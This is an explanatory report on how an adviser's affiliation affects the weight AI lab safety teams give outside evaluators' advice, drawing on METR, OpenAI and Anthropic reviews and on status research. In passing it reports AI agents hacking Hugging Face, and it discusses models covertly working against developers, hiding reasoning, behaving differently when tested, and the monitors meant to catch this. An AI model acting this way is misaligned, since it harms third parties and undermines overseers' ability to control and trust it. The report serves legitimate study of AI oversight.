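# How outside affiliations affect the weight AI labs' safety teams give a researcher's advice

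## Who advises a lab's safety team from outside

Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ safety teams to work out what could go wrong with their models and make it less likely. These teams also take advice from people at nonprofit research groups, universities, consultancies and government institutes. For years most of that advice came from a distance, but during 2026 some outside advisers began working on company premises, where they can see internal systems, and more are due to follow.

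An outsider's recommendation comes from someone affiliated with another organisation. A member of the safety team might take that affiliation as a sign of expertise or of freedom to say unwelcome things, but might also see the adviser as a stranger whose first duty is to that organisation. It isn't clear which reaction is stronger, or under what conditions.

In this report, the host lab is the AI company where the outsider works or gives advice. The internal safety team is the host lab's staff who assess and reduce the risks of its models. An external affiliation is any current or past tie to another organisation through a job, funding, ownership, a contract or membership.

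### Who receives the advice

"Safety team" is shorthand for several groups with different jobs. Ahead of the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team, which forecasts and measures capabilities that could lead to catastrophe; safety and alignment researchers, who try to make models reliable and get them to follow human intent; and platform safety teams, which write the usage policies, monitor models in production and pass on what they learn. A proposal to redesign a test for dangerous capabilities would go to the preparedness team, while a worry about customers misusing a product would go to platform safety.

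Staff at this level can fix a tool or rewrite a test, but more senior people decide whether to hold back a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to a report by the Dutch news site Tweakers, *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every company name one senior employee who must answer for its response to outside findings (its example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer), and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. Part of the reasoning is that a concern may otherwise stay within the team whose work the outsider was examining.

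A recommendation often has two audiences, which may react differently. The safety team can check a technical claim by rerunning the test or reading the code, but it may also have built what the outsider is criticising. Executives and directors mostly can't check it, and they bear the consequences of a delay, so they have more reason to ask who is making the claim. This is inference, but at least one account describes the two groups acting differently, though it comes from a party to a dispute. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, saw outside auditors haggling for small improvements in access after the chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised much more. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, and "Nobody had a good answer", according to the statement reprinted in the newsletter thezvi.

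### How the outsiders got inside

The older arrangement is remote testing. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR query the model over the internet, including a variant without the usual guardrails. It also showed METR the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire. An evaluator with this kind of access learns much more about the model than about the company.

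Embedded assessment is meant to close that gap. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, define it as giving independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and nonpublic information comparable to what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers have, typically on site. An embedded evaluator, then, is someone who works for another organisation and assesses a lab from inside with access like an employee's. The practice is less than a year old:

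- March 2026: One METR employee spends three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the machinery with which the company monitors its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment at a leading AI developer. METR published its account on March 26, by the dates in METR's *Updates*.
- July 21 to August 11: METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each send one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise.
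- July 29 to August 16: Two METR employees and one from Redwood spend six days in all at OpenAI, over three visits. They are investigating an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commits the company to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing access", company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. On September 12 Altman promises "employee-like access" at OpenAI.
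- September 29: AI executives meet President Trump at the White House over a one-page voluntary accord. As CNBC (2026) reported, Trump encouraged companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.
- November 16: OpenAI signs agreements with four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Nearly all of this is voluntary. The exception is Illinois, where a law will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of American legislation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Until then, they point out, the company controls the terms, whether it opts in to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one.

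The November agreements give four outside groups different jobs at OpenAI. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

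"Some" falls well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, observed that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. For now, an assessor under these terms has fewer chances than a colleague would to hear why a proposal is unpopular or to argue for it informally.

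### The kinds of tie

Embedded evaluators are one of several kinds of outside adviser, though they get most of the attention. The kinds differ in who pays the adviser, who can dismiss them and what they are allowed to see.

| Adviser | Who pays | Who can dismiss them | What they may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Varies; METR pays its own staff and takes no fee from the lab | Their own employer; the host lab can end the visit | Internal systems, documents and staff, within agreed limits |
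| Contractor | The host lab, usually through the contractor's firm | The firm; the host lab can end the contract | What the job requires |
| Academic with a second post | The university and the lab, each for its own post | Each employer, from its own post | Depends on the lab contract; can come close to staff access |
| Visiting fellow | The lab, the home institution or a sponsor | Whoever grants the fellowship; the host lab can end the stay | Usually the material for one project |
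| Government tester | The government | The government; the lab can leave a voluntary agreement | Models and products, sometimes before release |
| Employee who came from an evaluator | The host lab | The host lab | What colleagues in the same job see |

The host lab can't fire an embedded evaluator, but it can control the evaluator's access. During the summer exercise at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that under the November agreements, OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the visiting team. This veto is weaker than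 the power to fire someone, but a researcher who irritates the host may still not get a second visit.

Contractors can work in the same place and do much the same work. Anthropic is bringing in employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reported that Anthropic is paying for this directly. These contractors are also "embedded", since the word describes where people work and what they can see, not who pays them. Goodfire is a borderline case even among OpenAI's four assessors, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers of its findings. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

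One person can also have several affiliations at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face incident by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, lists Wijk and Cotra at the top as METR staff and Greenblatt as a Redwood employee contracting with METR for the job. An OpenAI engineer who read the findings could have thought of Greenblatt as a Redwood researcher, a METR researcher, or just one of the people who had been in the office that week.

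Labs have documented their work with evaluators far better than the position of academics and fellows, so the table's entries for those two describe typical posts rather than known cases. A professor with a part-time post at a lab belongs to both institutions. The university keeps paying if the lab post ends, which gives the professor some protection if the lab is displeased. A visiting fellow may have no such protection and may be hoping for a job offer at the end of the stay.

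Government testers work for an employer that the lab cannot easily ignore. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, so that the testers could learn how the system fitted together before they attacked the released version. OpenAI could in principle end the agreement, but doing so would be more awkward than ending a consultancy contract.

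The last group is employees who used to work for an evaluator. They are formally insiders, since the lab pays them, can dismiss them and gives them staff access. But colleagues know about their past affiliation, and some will assume that old loyalties or friendships persist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a cooling-off period both for people who leave a lab to audit and for auditors who join one. Charnock and colleagues also support cooling-off periods, but they warn against excluding everyone who has ever had a connection to a lab, because so few people have the expertise.

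### The question

The question is whether an adviser's affiliation changes what a safety team does with a recommendation when its content is held fixed. For example, a team might receive a memo recommending that it change how it tests models before release. Every version of the memo has the same evidence, reasoning and wording, and only the affiliation under the author's name differs: the lab's own preparedness team, METR, Accenture or a government institute.

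Holding the content of advice fixed matters because, in practice, it varies with the adviser's affiliation. An evaluator who can read the code will probably give better advice than one who can only send prompts to the model, and a team that follows the better advice may be responding only to its quality. Much of Charnock and colleagues' case for embedding rests on this improvement in what outsiders can find out. They may well be right, but how insiders treat those findings is a separate question. Selection also makes the effect of affiliation harder to isolate. When the host approves visitors one by one, it admits people it was already willing to hear from, so a high rate of accepting their advice would reveal little about how it treats outsiders in general.

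No published study appears to have varied an adviser's affiliation inside an AI lab and recorded how the safety team responded, so the evidence is limited to accounts of single engagements. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic fixed one problem from the March pilot less than 24 hours after METR identified it. CNA reported that after the summer exercise, OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. METR has also published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for a model called gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up.

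These accounts show that outside advice can lead to action, but nobody knows whether the same teams would have acted faster or slower if a colleague had found the same problems. Security flaws are also an easy case, because once someone has demonstrated one, there is little left to dispute and the team hardly needs to consider who reported it. Affiliation can matter more when the advice depends on judgement, such as whether a test is good enough or whether a release should wait. Nearly all the usable evidence on that kind of advice comes from psychology experiments and other workplaces, so any conclusion about AI labs has to be inferred from it.

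## What it means to give advice weight, and how to measure it

To compare how a safety team treats insiders and outsiders, one needs some measure of how much it listens. Psychologists usually get one by asking for estimates. A participant guesses a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then sees another person's guess and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the distance the participant moved, as a share of the distance to the adviser's answer:

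weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a safety team believes that its monitoring system catches 90% of an AI agent's harmful actions. An outside researcher estimates 70%, and the team settles on 84%. The team has moved 6 points of a possible 20, so the weight it gave the advice is (84 − 90) / (70 − 90) = 0.30. The weight would be 0 if the team ignored the researcher and 1 if it adopted the researcher's figure. If the team gave the same memo a weight of 0.30 with an evaluator's name on it and 0.45 with a colleague's, the difference of 0.15 would be the effect of affiliation.

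The formula requires a first estimate recorded before the advice arrived, and labs seldom publish one. It also fails when the adviser agrees with the team, because the gap between their estimates is then zero. Agreement can still matter a great deal, since it may make the team more confident or lead it to stop looking for problems.

In experiments of this kind, people usually move well under halfway toward the adviser's answer, even when the adviser is about as accurate as they are. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but see only the adviser's conclusion. That may apply less to an evaluator who can demonstrate a flaw or explain a worry in person. But participants have little attachment to their guesses, while a safety team may have spent months building what the evaluator is criticizing. It's hard to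 say which difference matters more, so the size of the discount may not carry over to AI labs.

The same line of research suggests that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This could be a bias, but it is partly justified statistically. A new adviser might be either good, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point, or poor, with a standard deviation of 3. If errors are normally distributed, a perfect answer is three times as likely from the good adviser as from the poor one, while an answer that is 4 points off is about 400 times as likely from the poor one. The adviser would need six perfect answers to make up for that miss. An evaluator who reports a vulnerability that turns out not to exist could be in a similar position, with few chances to recover during a three-week visit.

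### How much weight advice deserves

A low weight can be right, because some advisers' advice is unreliable. The standard benchmark is the weighting that gives the smallest expected error when the team's view and the adviser's are treated as two noisy measurements of the same quantity.

Let s² be the variance of the team's errors (their average squared size) and a² the variance of the adviser's. The team may also suspect that the adviser's other ties pull the advice in some direction. If it knew the size of that bias, it could subtract it. Since it doesn't, its uncertainty about the bias adds another variance, t². When the team gives the adviser a weight of w, and the errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

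(1 − w)² s² + w² (a² + t²)

This is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + a² + t²)

The numbers below are invented, but they show how one affiliation can push the weight both ways.

| Adviser | s² | a² | t² | Best weight | Variance of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the team, no suspicion of bias | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Tie signals greater skill | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
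| Same skill, but the tie also raises suspicion | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 2.40 |

A respected employer raises the best weight from 0.50 to 0.67. If the same employer also makes the team wonder whose side the adviser is on, the weight drops to 0.40, below the 0.50 for an adviser who brings neither a signal of skill nor that suspicion. The two effects cancel when t² is 2. Disclosing a tie matters in this model because it can change t².

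Even the suspected adviser is worth listening to, since the advice reduces the variance from 4 to 2.40. The team can also misjudge the bias. If the adviser in the last row has no bias, a weight of 0.40 leaves a variance of 1.76 instead of 1.33. If the suspicion is justified and the team still gives a weight of 0.67, the variance is 3.11 instead of 2.40. With these numbers, trusting the adviser too much adds more variance than trusting them too little, but ignoring them leaves a higher variance than either error.

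All this assumes that the team and the adviser make unrelated mistakes. Colleagues' mistakes are often related, because they read the same documents, use the same tools and may have talked each other into the same assumptions. Averaging two judgements that each have a variance of 4 gives a variance of 2 if their errors are uncorrelated, but 3 if they correlate at 0.5. An outsider can therefore be more useful than a colleague without being more skilled.

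Independent errors can be a large advantage. An outsider with independent errors could have a total variance of 12, three times that of the colleague whose errors correlate with the team's at 0.5, and still improve the team's estimate by the same amount. The right weight for that outsider would be only 0.25, against 0.50 for the colleague. So a lab that gives outsiders half the weight it gives its own staff doesn't necessarily undervalue them. To judge that, one would have to know how accurate each group is and how strongly its errors correlate with the team's, and nobody has measured either inside a lab.

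### Why a release decision is harder to score

The formula works much better for a numerical estimate, such as the share of attacks a monitor catches, than for a recommendation to delay a release. Suppose a team holds back any model that it thinks has at least a 10% chance of giving serious help to an attacker. The team starts at 5%, an adviser argues for 20%, and the team moves to 9%. The weight is about 0.27, and the team releases the model on schedule. With a weight of about 0.33, the team would have reached 10% and stopped the release. Someone who saw only the decision would record no influence in the first case and complete influence in the second.

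Counting the days of delay gives a finer scale but doesn't solve the problem. A recommendation to delay combines a belief about the model with a view about how much risk is acceptable and what a delay would cost, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the date. Their recommendations also can't be scored against a true value, so the benchmark for the right weight doesn't apply. And executives may overrule a safety team that the adviser has fully convinced.

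To measure the weight a lab gives advice, it helps to ask separately whether the lab heard the advice, believed it and acted on it. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains why the company turned down an outside reviewer's request to run all its tests with a method that lets a model make several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from repeating everything. It had evidently heard the advice but didn't believe the extra work was worthwhile.

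Believing advice doesn't always lead to action either. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they largely agreed with two reviews of their work and saw many ways to improve both the report and the company's safeguards. They published it as it stood because they thought the subject too timely to wait for consensus. In an appendix to the full report, Anthropic (2025) also listed projects that its staff had identified while writing. One was to monitor AI agents automatically across most internal uses. Staff thought that if such a monitor could also stop an agent, it might cut the risk more than tenfold. Insiders' good ideas can go unfinished too, so affiliation isn't necessarily the reason an outsider's proposal is delayed.

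People can also change what they say without changing what they think. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, with three months of better tooling, replace an entry-level researcher. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, and Anthropic reported zero out of 16. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised the possibility that the follow-up had put pressure on them. By the formula, these five gave their colleagues a weight of 1, but they may have changed their answers because they were pressed or because they had misread the question the first time.

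### Counting recommendations: the gpt-oss review

When advice comes as a list of requests, an observer can count how many the lab carries out. This adoption rate measures action, and the fullest public example is METR's review of gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025.

The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain it. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested whether it reached the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. METR reviewed the method but not the decision to release the model. OpenAI sent METR an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model. OpenAI's researchers also met the reviewers to answer questions. METR submitted 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency.

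OpenAI and METR counted the results differently. OpenAI also published totals for all its outside reviewers, who included the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

| Recommendations | Who counted | High-urgency items adopted | All items adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's | OpenAI, as METR reports it | No separate figure | 9 of 17 |
| METR's | METR | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |
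| All outside reviewers' | OpenAI | 9 of 12 | 11 of 22 |

METR repeats OpenAI's figure of nine adopted recommendations in its text, but its breakdown by category adds up to eight, so the adoption rate is either 53% or 47%. The totals for all reviewers don't fit METR's figures either. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the total of 22 leaves five from other reviewers, but subtracting METR's six urgent recommendations from the total of 12 urgent ones leaves six. OpenAI must have grouped or labelled some recommendations differently.

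Two honest counts of implemented recommendations can differ. METR, for example, had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI's model card lists this recommendation as implemented, saying that OpenAI clarified the criteria and edited the paper. METR counted it as only partly implemented. OpenAI had first told METR that the decision was a "holistic process", and later that it had internal thresholds, registered in advance, for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had answered the question, but METR most wanted something outsiders could check.

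By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. Adoption also varied by subject. Four of the urgent items concerned elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, and OpenAI adopted all four. It adopted only two of METR's six proposals for additional evaluations, one of them urgent. OpenAI may have followed METR's labels, or the urgent items may have been the ones that fitted best with work already under way.

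The overall rate is also hard to interpret because OpenAI restricted what could go on the list. Under its guidelines, a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and better testing, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This excluded most of the advice that a lab would find painful, such as "redesign your training" or "don't release the weights", so METR couldn't score a failure for either. In one case the rules may have lowered the rate, because an earlier version had included safeguards and OpenAI didn't adopt the one METR suggested.

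The adoption rate counts each adopted item as one, although some took much more work than others. OpenAI met one request by adding some text stating what money, expertise and data it assumed a poorly resourced attacker would have. In response to another, it added a new test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. This was apparently TroubleshootingBench, which required specialists to write questions about 52 protocols and 12 people with PhDs to take the test as a human baseline.

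The main limitation is that nobody has published how many suggestions OpenAI's own researchers made during the same weeks, or how many of those the company used. If it adopted 80% of them, METR's 47% would suggest that it gave outsiders' advice much less weight, whereas if it adopted 30%, METR would seem to have had unusual influence. Some of METR's requests may also have duplicated other reviewers' requests or work that OpenAI had already planned.

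Comparing OpenAI's paper before and after the review would help show what the review changed. METR's post originally included a small part of such a comparison, describing how the published paper differed from the earlier draft on thresholds. OpenAI had the right to approve the post and asked METR to remove the passage because OpenAI treats unreleased drafts as confidential. That policy may be reasonable, but under it readers can't see the closest thing to the first estimate that the weight-of-advice formula requires.

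### Inside and outside reviews of the same report

Anthropic has come closer to the missing comparison. In the summer of 2025 it drafted its pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that one of its models would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR both reviewed the draft, with access to non-public evidence. Both agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible.

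They also both found faults in the argument. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the group that wrote the report described the internal team as checking every fact and repeating much of the analysis. That team disputed some of the framing, while METR disputed some details. METR's requests are easier to follow because it published them with a record of the process:

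- It wanted Anthropic to say how complex a task had to be before the model could no longer hide its reasoning.
- It recommended that Anthropic document worrying incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers.
- It proposed testing the company's monitors on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.
- It suggested filtering discussions of scheming out of the training data.
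- It asked for a public summary of some redacted evidence about how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models.

Anthropic granted the last of these in the final report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft, and 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the published version. Because a few of the remaining issues were new, the revisions must have removed more than 11 of the original 23.

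In the clearest case of influence, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put any pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic says the first answer came from an internal miscommunication that it discovered only because of METR's questions. Bowman and colleagues add that the whole exercise supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make their reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

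This fits the point about independent errors, since people inside the company shared a mistaken belief that an outsider had no reason to share. But the episode doesn't show that Anthropic gives METR more weight than its own reviewers, because staff can look up the answer to a factual question without putting much trust in whoever asks it. Bowman and colleagues credit most of the changes to the drafting process and the two reviews together, so there is no separate adoption rate for each reviewer. The reviews also weren't fully independent, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal team's review shortly after METR began. METR may have taken an objection from that draft, or Anthropic may have acted because it heard the same complaint twice.

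The arrangement continued with Claude Opus 4.6, where the sequence is clearer. METR received the report on February 11, 2026, and sent back a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then removed two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones. One of the two significant issues it removed was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main possible source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training could also produce them. The other was that the report hadn't specified which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

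METR made the same nine recommendations in both versions of its review. It still wanted Anthropic to study whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and to raise the monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Anthropic could repair an argument in six days, but it could hardly run new experiments or extend a monitoring system in that time. But effort doesn't explain every refusal. METR also wanted the report to state that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. Anthropic could have added this in a sentence, and the 2025 report had included it, but the issue remained after the revision.

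Some objections disappeared because METR changed its mind. It had called the evidence about power-seeking incentives in the training environments a significant problem. Anthropic then privately shared more results, including a human check of the 4% of environments that an automated scan had missed, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. A shrinking list of objections can therefore mean that the lab followed the advice or that the adviser was persuaded by the lab's explanation. Determining which happened requires a record of each side's initial position.

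The headline ratings are even less informative about influence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR based its own view partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. Because the two ratings matched, the weight of advice can't be calculated here, even though METR severely criticized the reasoning.

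Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's advice may have contributed, since its March review of the Opus 4.6 report had questioned the evidence for a similar "very low" rating. But the new report also covered six more months of development, and Anthropic might have raised the rating even without METR's advice.

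## Affiliation as a sign of competence

In the benchmark model, the weight an adviser deserves depends on how large their errors tend to be. A safety team that has just met an adviser doesn't know how large those errors are, but it knows who employs them. If the team believes METR or the UK AI Security Institute hires mostly strong researchers, it can treat the employer as evidence about the person. A status signal is a visible tie that people use as evidence in this way.

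An adviser's affiliation can signal competence, but it is distinct from their skill and their track record. Someone in their first week at a respected evaluator has the affiliation but no record there, and perhaps only moderate skill. An independent researcher who has found serious flaws in several monitoring systems may have both skill and a record without such an affiliation. Few studies can separate these factors cleanly, because a well-known name brings to mind an employer, a body of work and a general reputation at once.

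Ties can also improve the advice itself. Podolny (2001), in *Networks as the Pipes and Prisms of the Market*, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that ties can reduce. A firm that is unsure how to make what its customers want can get information through its ties, which then act as pipes. Customers who are unsure whether the firm's product is good can judge the firm by its ties, which then act as a prism. A tie can act as a prism even if nothing passes along it. Kilduff and Krackhardt, in *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations*, retell a story about an acquaintance who asked Baron de Rothschild for a loan. The baron reputedly refused, but offered to walk arm in arm with the man across the floor of the Stock Exchange, after which the man would have plenty of willing lenders.

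A job at METR can add weight to a researcher's advice in two ways. A researcher who has tested several companies' models may write a better memo because they recognise a problem that the lab's staff have never met. The staff may also read the memo more charitably because METR's name is on it. If the memo's content stays the same, only the second effect remains.

### The argument that ties raise weight

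The case for expecting a respected affiliation to raise the weight of advice has four steps:

1. The team can see the tie.
2. People who have the tie are, on average, more skilled than people who don't.
3. The team can't cheaply judge the advice itself.
4. The team therefore leans on the tie, and moves further toward the adviser than it otherwise would.

There is nothing irrational about this. If the tie really does go with skill, ignoring it would throw away information.

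Perceived ties matter more to a person's reputation than actual ones. In *Bringing the Individual Back In*, Kilduff and Krackhardt (1994) compared two ways of establishing whether someone at work had a prominent friend. They used the conventional method of mapping who was friends with whom, and they also asked colleagues what they perceived. People whose colleagues believed they had a prominent friend had a better reputation as performers, but actually having such a friend made no difference. Kilduff and Krackhardt had predicted this from balance theory, which holds that people want their beliefs about relationships to fit together, so it would be uncomfortable to think that an admired colleague is close to a mediocre one.

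The causation could partly run the other way, since people may assume that good performers have important friends. Kilduff and Krackhardt also studied friendships within organisations, which differ from a job at an evaluator. Still, their result suggests that mistaken beliefs about an adviser's ties could matter at a lab. For example, an engineer who took Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt for METR staff during the Hugging Face investigation would have let METR's reputation affect how they weighed his advice.

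Nobody has measured how well an evaluation organization's name predicts the skill of the people it sends. A standards body provides the best evidence on whether such a signal can be accurate and whether people need it.

### Missing names at a standards body

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a voluntary organisation that writes the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and during the early 2000s clerical staff announced each one by email. When submissions piled up, typically just before a meeting, the staff often typed "et al." instead of listing every author. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, treated this as a natural experiment, because the staff sometimes left out a prominent person's name for reasons unrelated to the draft. They counted authors as prominent if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a position similar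 to editing a journal.

Drafts that arrived in a rush might do badly anyway. To allow for this, Simcoe and Waguespack also looked at drafts where "et al." hid only the names of less prominent authors. The estimates below come from their simplest model, which covers 3,719 drafts people submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003.

| Authors | Chance of publication, all names shown | Chance of publication, names hidden by "et al." |
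|---|---|---|
| No working-group chair | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Chair among the authors (and among any hidden names) | 15.5% | 3.9% |

A visible chair added 10 percentage points. Hiding names in the email was associated with a drop of 5 points for ordinary drafts and 11.6 points for drafts where a chair's name was hidden. The 6.6-point difference is the estimated effect of the prominent name, which suggests that about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage came from readers seeing who they were. The abstract of the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three-quarters. That's a lot for such a weak intervention, since anyone who opened the draft would have seen the full list of authors on its front page. But only 127 drafts had a hidden chair, so the exact share is uncertain.

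The engineers may have cared less about the title than about what the person had done. When Simcoe and Waguespack added the number of standards documents each author had published to their analysis, hiding a productive author's name still hurt a draft, but hiding a chair's name no longer made a measurable difference. Chairs tend to have published a lot, so the data can't fully separate the two. If the same holds in a lab, an evaluator's name would matter less to people who already know the researcher's earlier work.

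Simcoe and Waguespack also tested whether the signal was accurate. If reviewers had been lenient with chairs, the chairs' published documents should have been worse on average and received fewer citations. Within the IETF, they received more. Citations from American patents showed no clear difference, and the results for academic articles were mixed, with chairs' documents receiving fewer citations in one version of the analysis. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names had been a fair guide to quality. The support for this is modest, because colleagues inside the IETF may have cited chairs out of the same deference that the test was meant to detect.

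The most useful result for AI labs is that hiding a chair's name had no effect for a separate group of 1,326 drafts. Working groups had adopted these drafts, and had often more or less commissioned them, so they were far more likely to be published (47%, against 7% for the rest).

Simcoe and Waguespack attribute the contrast to limited attention. The IETF received about 80 new or revised manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages, and nobody could read them all. Commissioned drafts already had readers, but when the announcement of an uncommissioned draft left out a prominent author's name, the draft came up on fewer mailing lists and so had less chance to improve through discussion.

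Somebody at the lab will read what an embedded evaluator writes, because the lab invited the evaluator and assigned people to answer their questions. A stranger who emails a safety team about a possible flaw depends much more on a recognisable affiliation to be read. So part of the apparent trust in prestigious advisers may only reflect that teams are more likely to open their messages.

### Reviewers who have to read the paper

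Reviewers at journals and conferences can't ignore a submission once they have agreed to review it, so peer review is a better test of whether names affect belief. The evidence for an effect is fairly strong for famous individuals and less clear for employers.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports the main experiment on employers, which took place at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to four reviewers, two from each group, though a few papers received only three reviews. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of a paper's quality, then tested whether the names and affiliations helped to predict the other reviewers' recommendations.

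Having an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied a paper's odds of a positive recommendation by 2.10. An author from a top-50 university multiplied them by 1.58, and a famous author by 1.63. If a paper would otherwise have had a 25% chance of being recommended by a reviewer, a company affiliation would raise that to about 41%, and a university affiliation to about 35%. The model included both fame and employer, so the company effect isn't simply due to companies employing famous people, at least as the researchers defined fame (100 publications, and three or more earlier papers at the conference).

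These figures may exaggerate the effect, or show one where none exists. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, pointed out that two blind reviewers give only a rough measure of quality. In the WSDM data, the scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper correlated at just 0.38. If papers from Google are better on average, the blind scores miss part of that difference. In the statistical model, the missed part looks like favouritism, even if the reviewers who saw Google's name ignored it.

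Stelmakh and colleagues showed that the test could report bias at least half the time in simulations that had none, although its nominal false alarm rate was 5%. Some of these simulations assumed that reviewers agreed with each other much more than they had at WSDM. They acknowledge that their criticism doesn't establish that the WSDM reviewers were fair. But it leaves in doubt the 2.10 figure, which comes closest to measuring how much a company's name influences technical readers.

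Other studies of institutions have found mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment at the *American Economic Review* in which the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to reviewers who either could or couldn't see who wrote them. This made little difference for authors at the top and bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. If prestige simply raised scores, authors at the top institutions should have gained the most from being identified.

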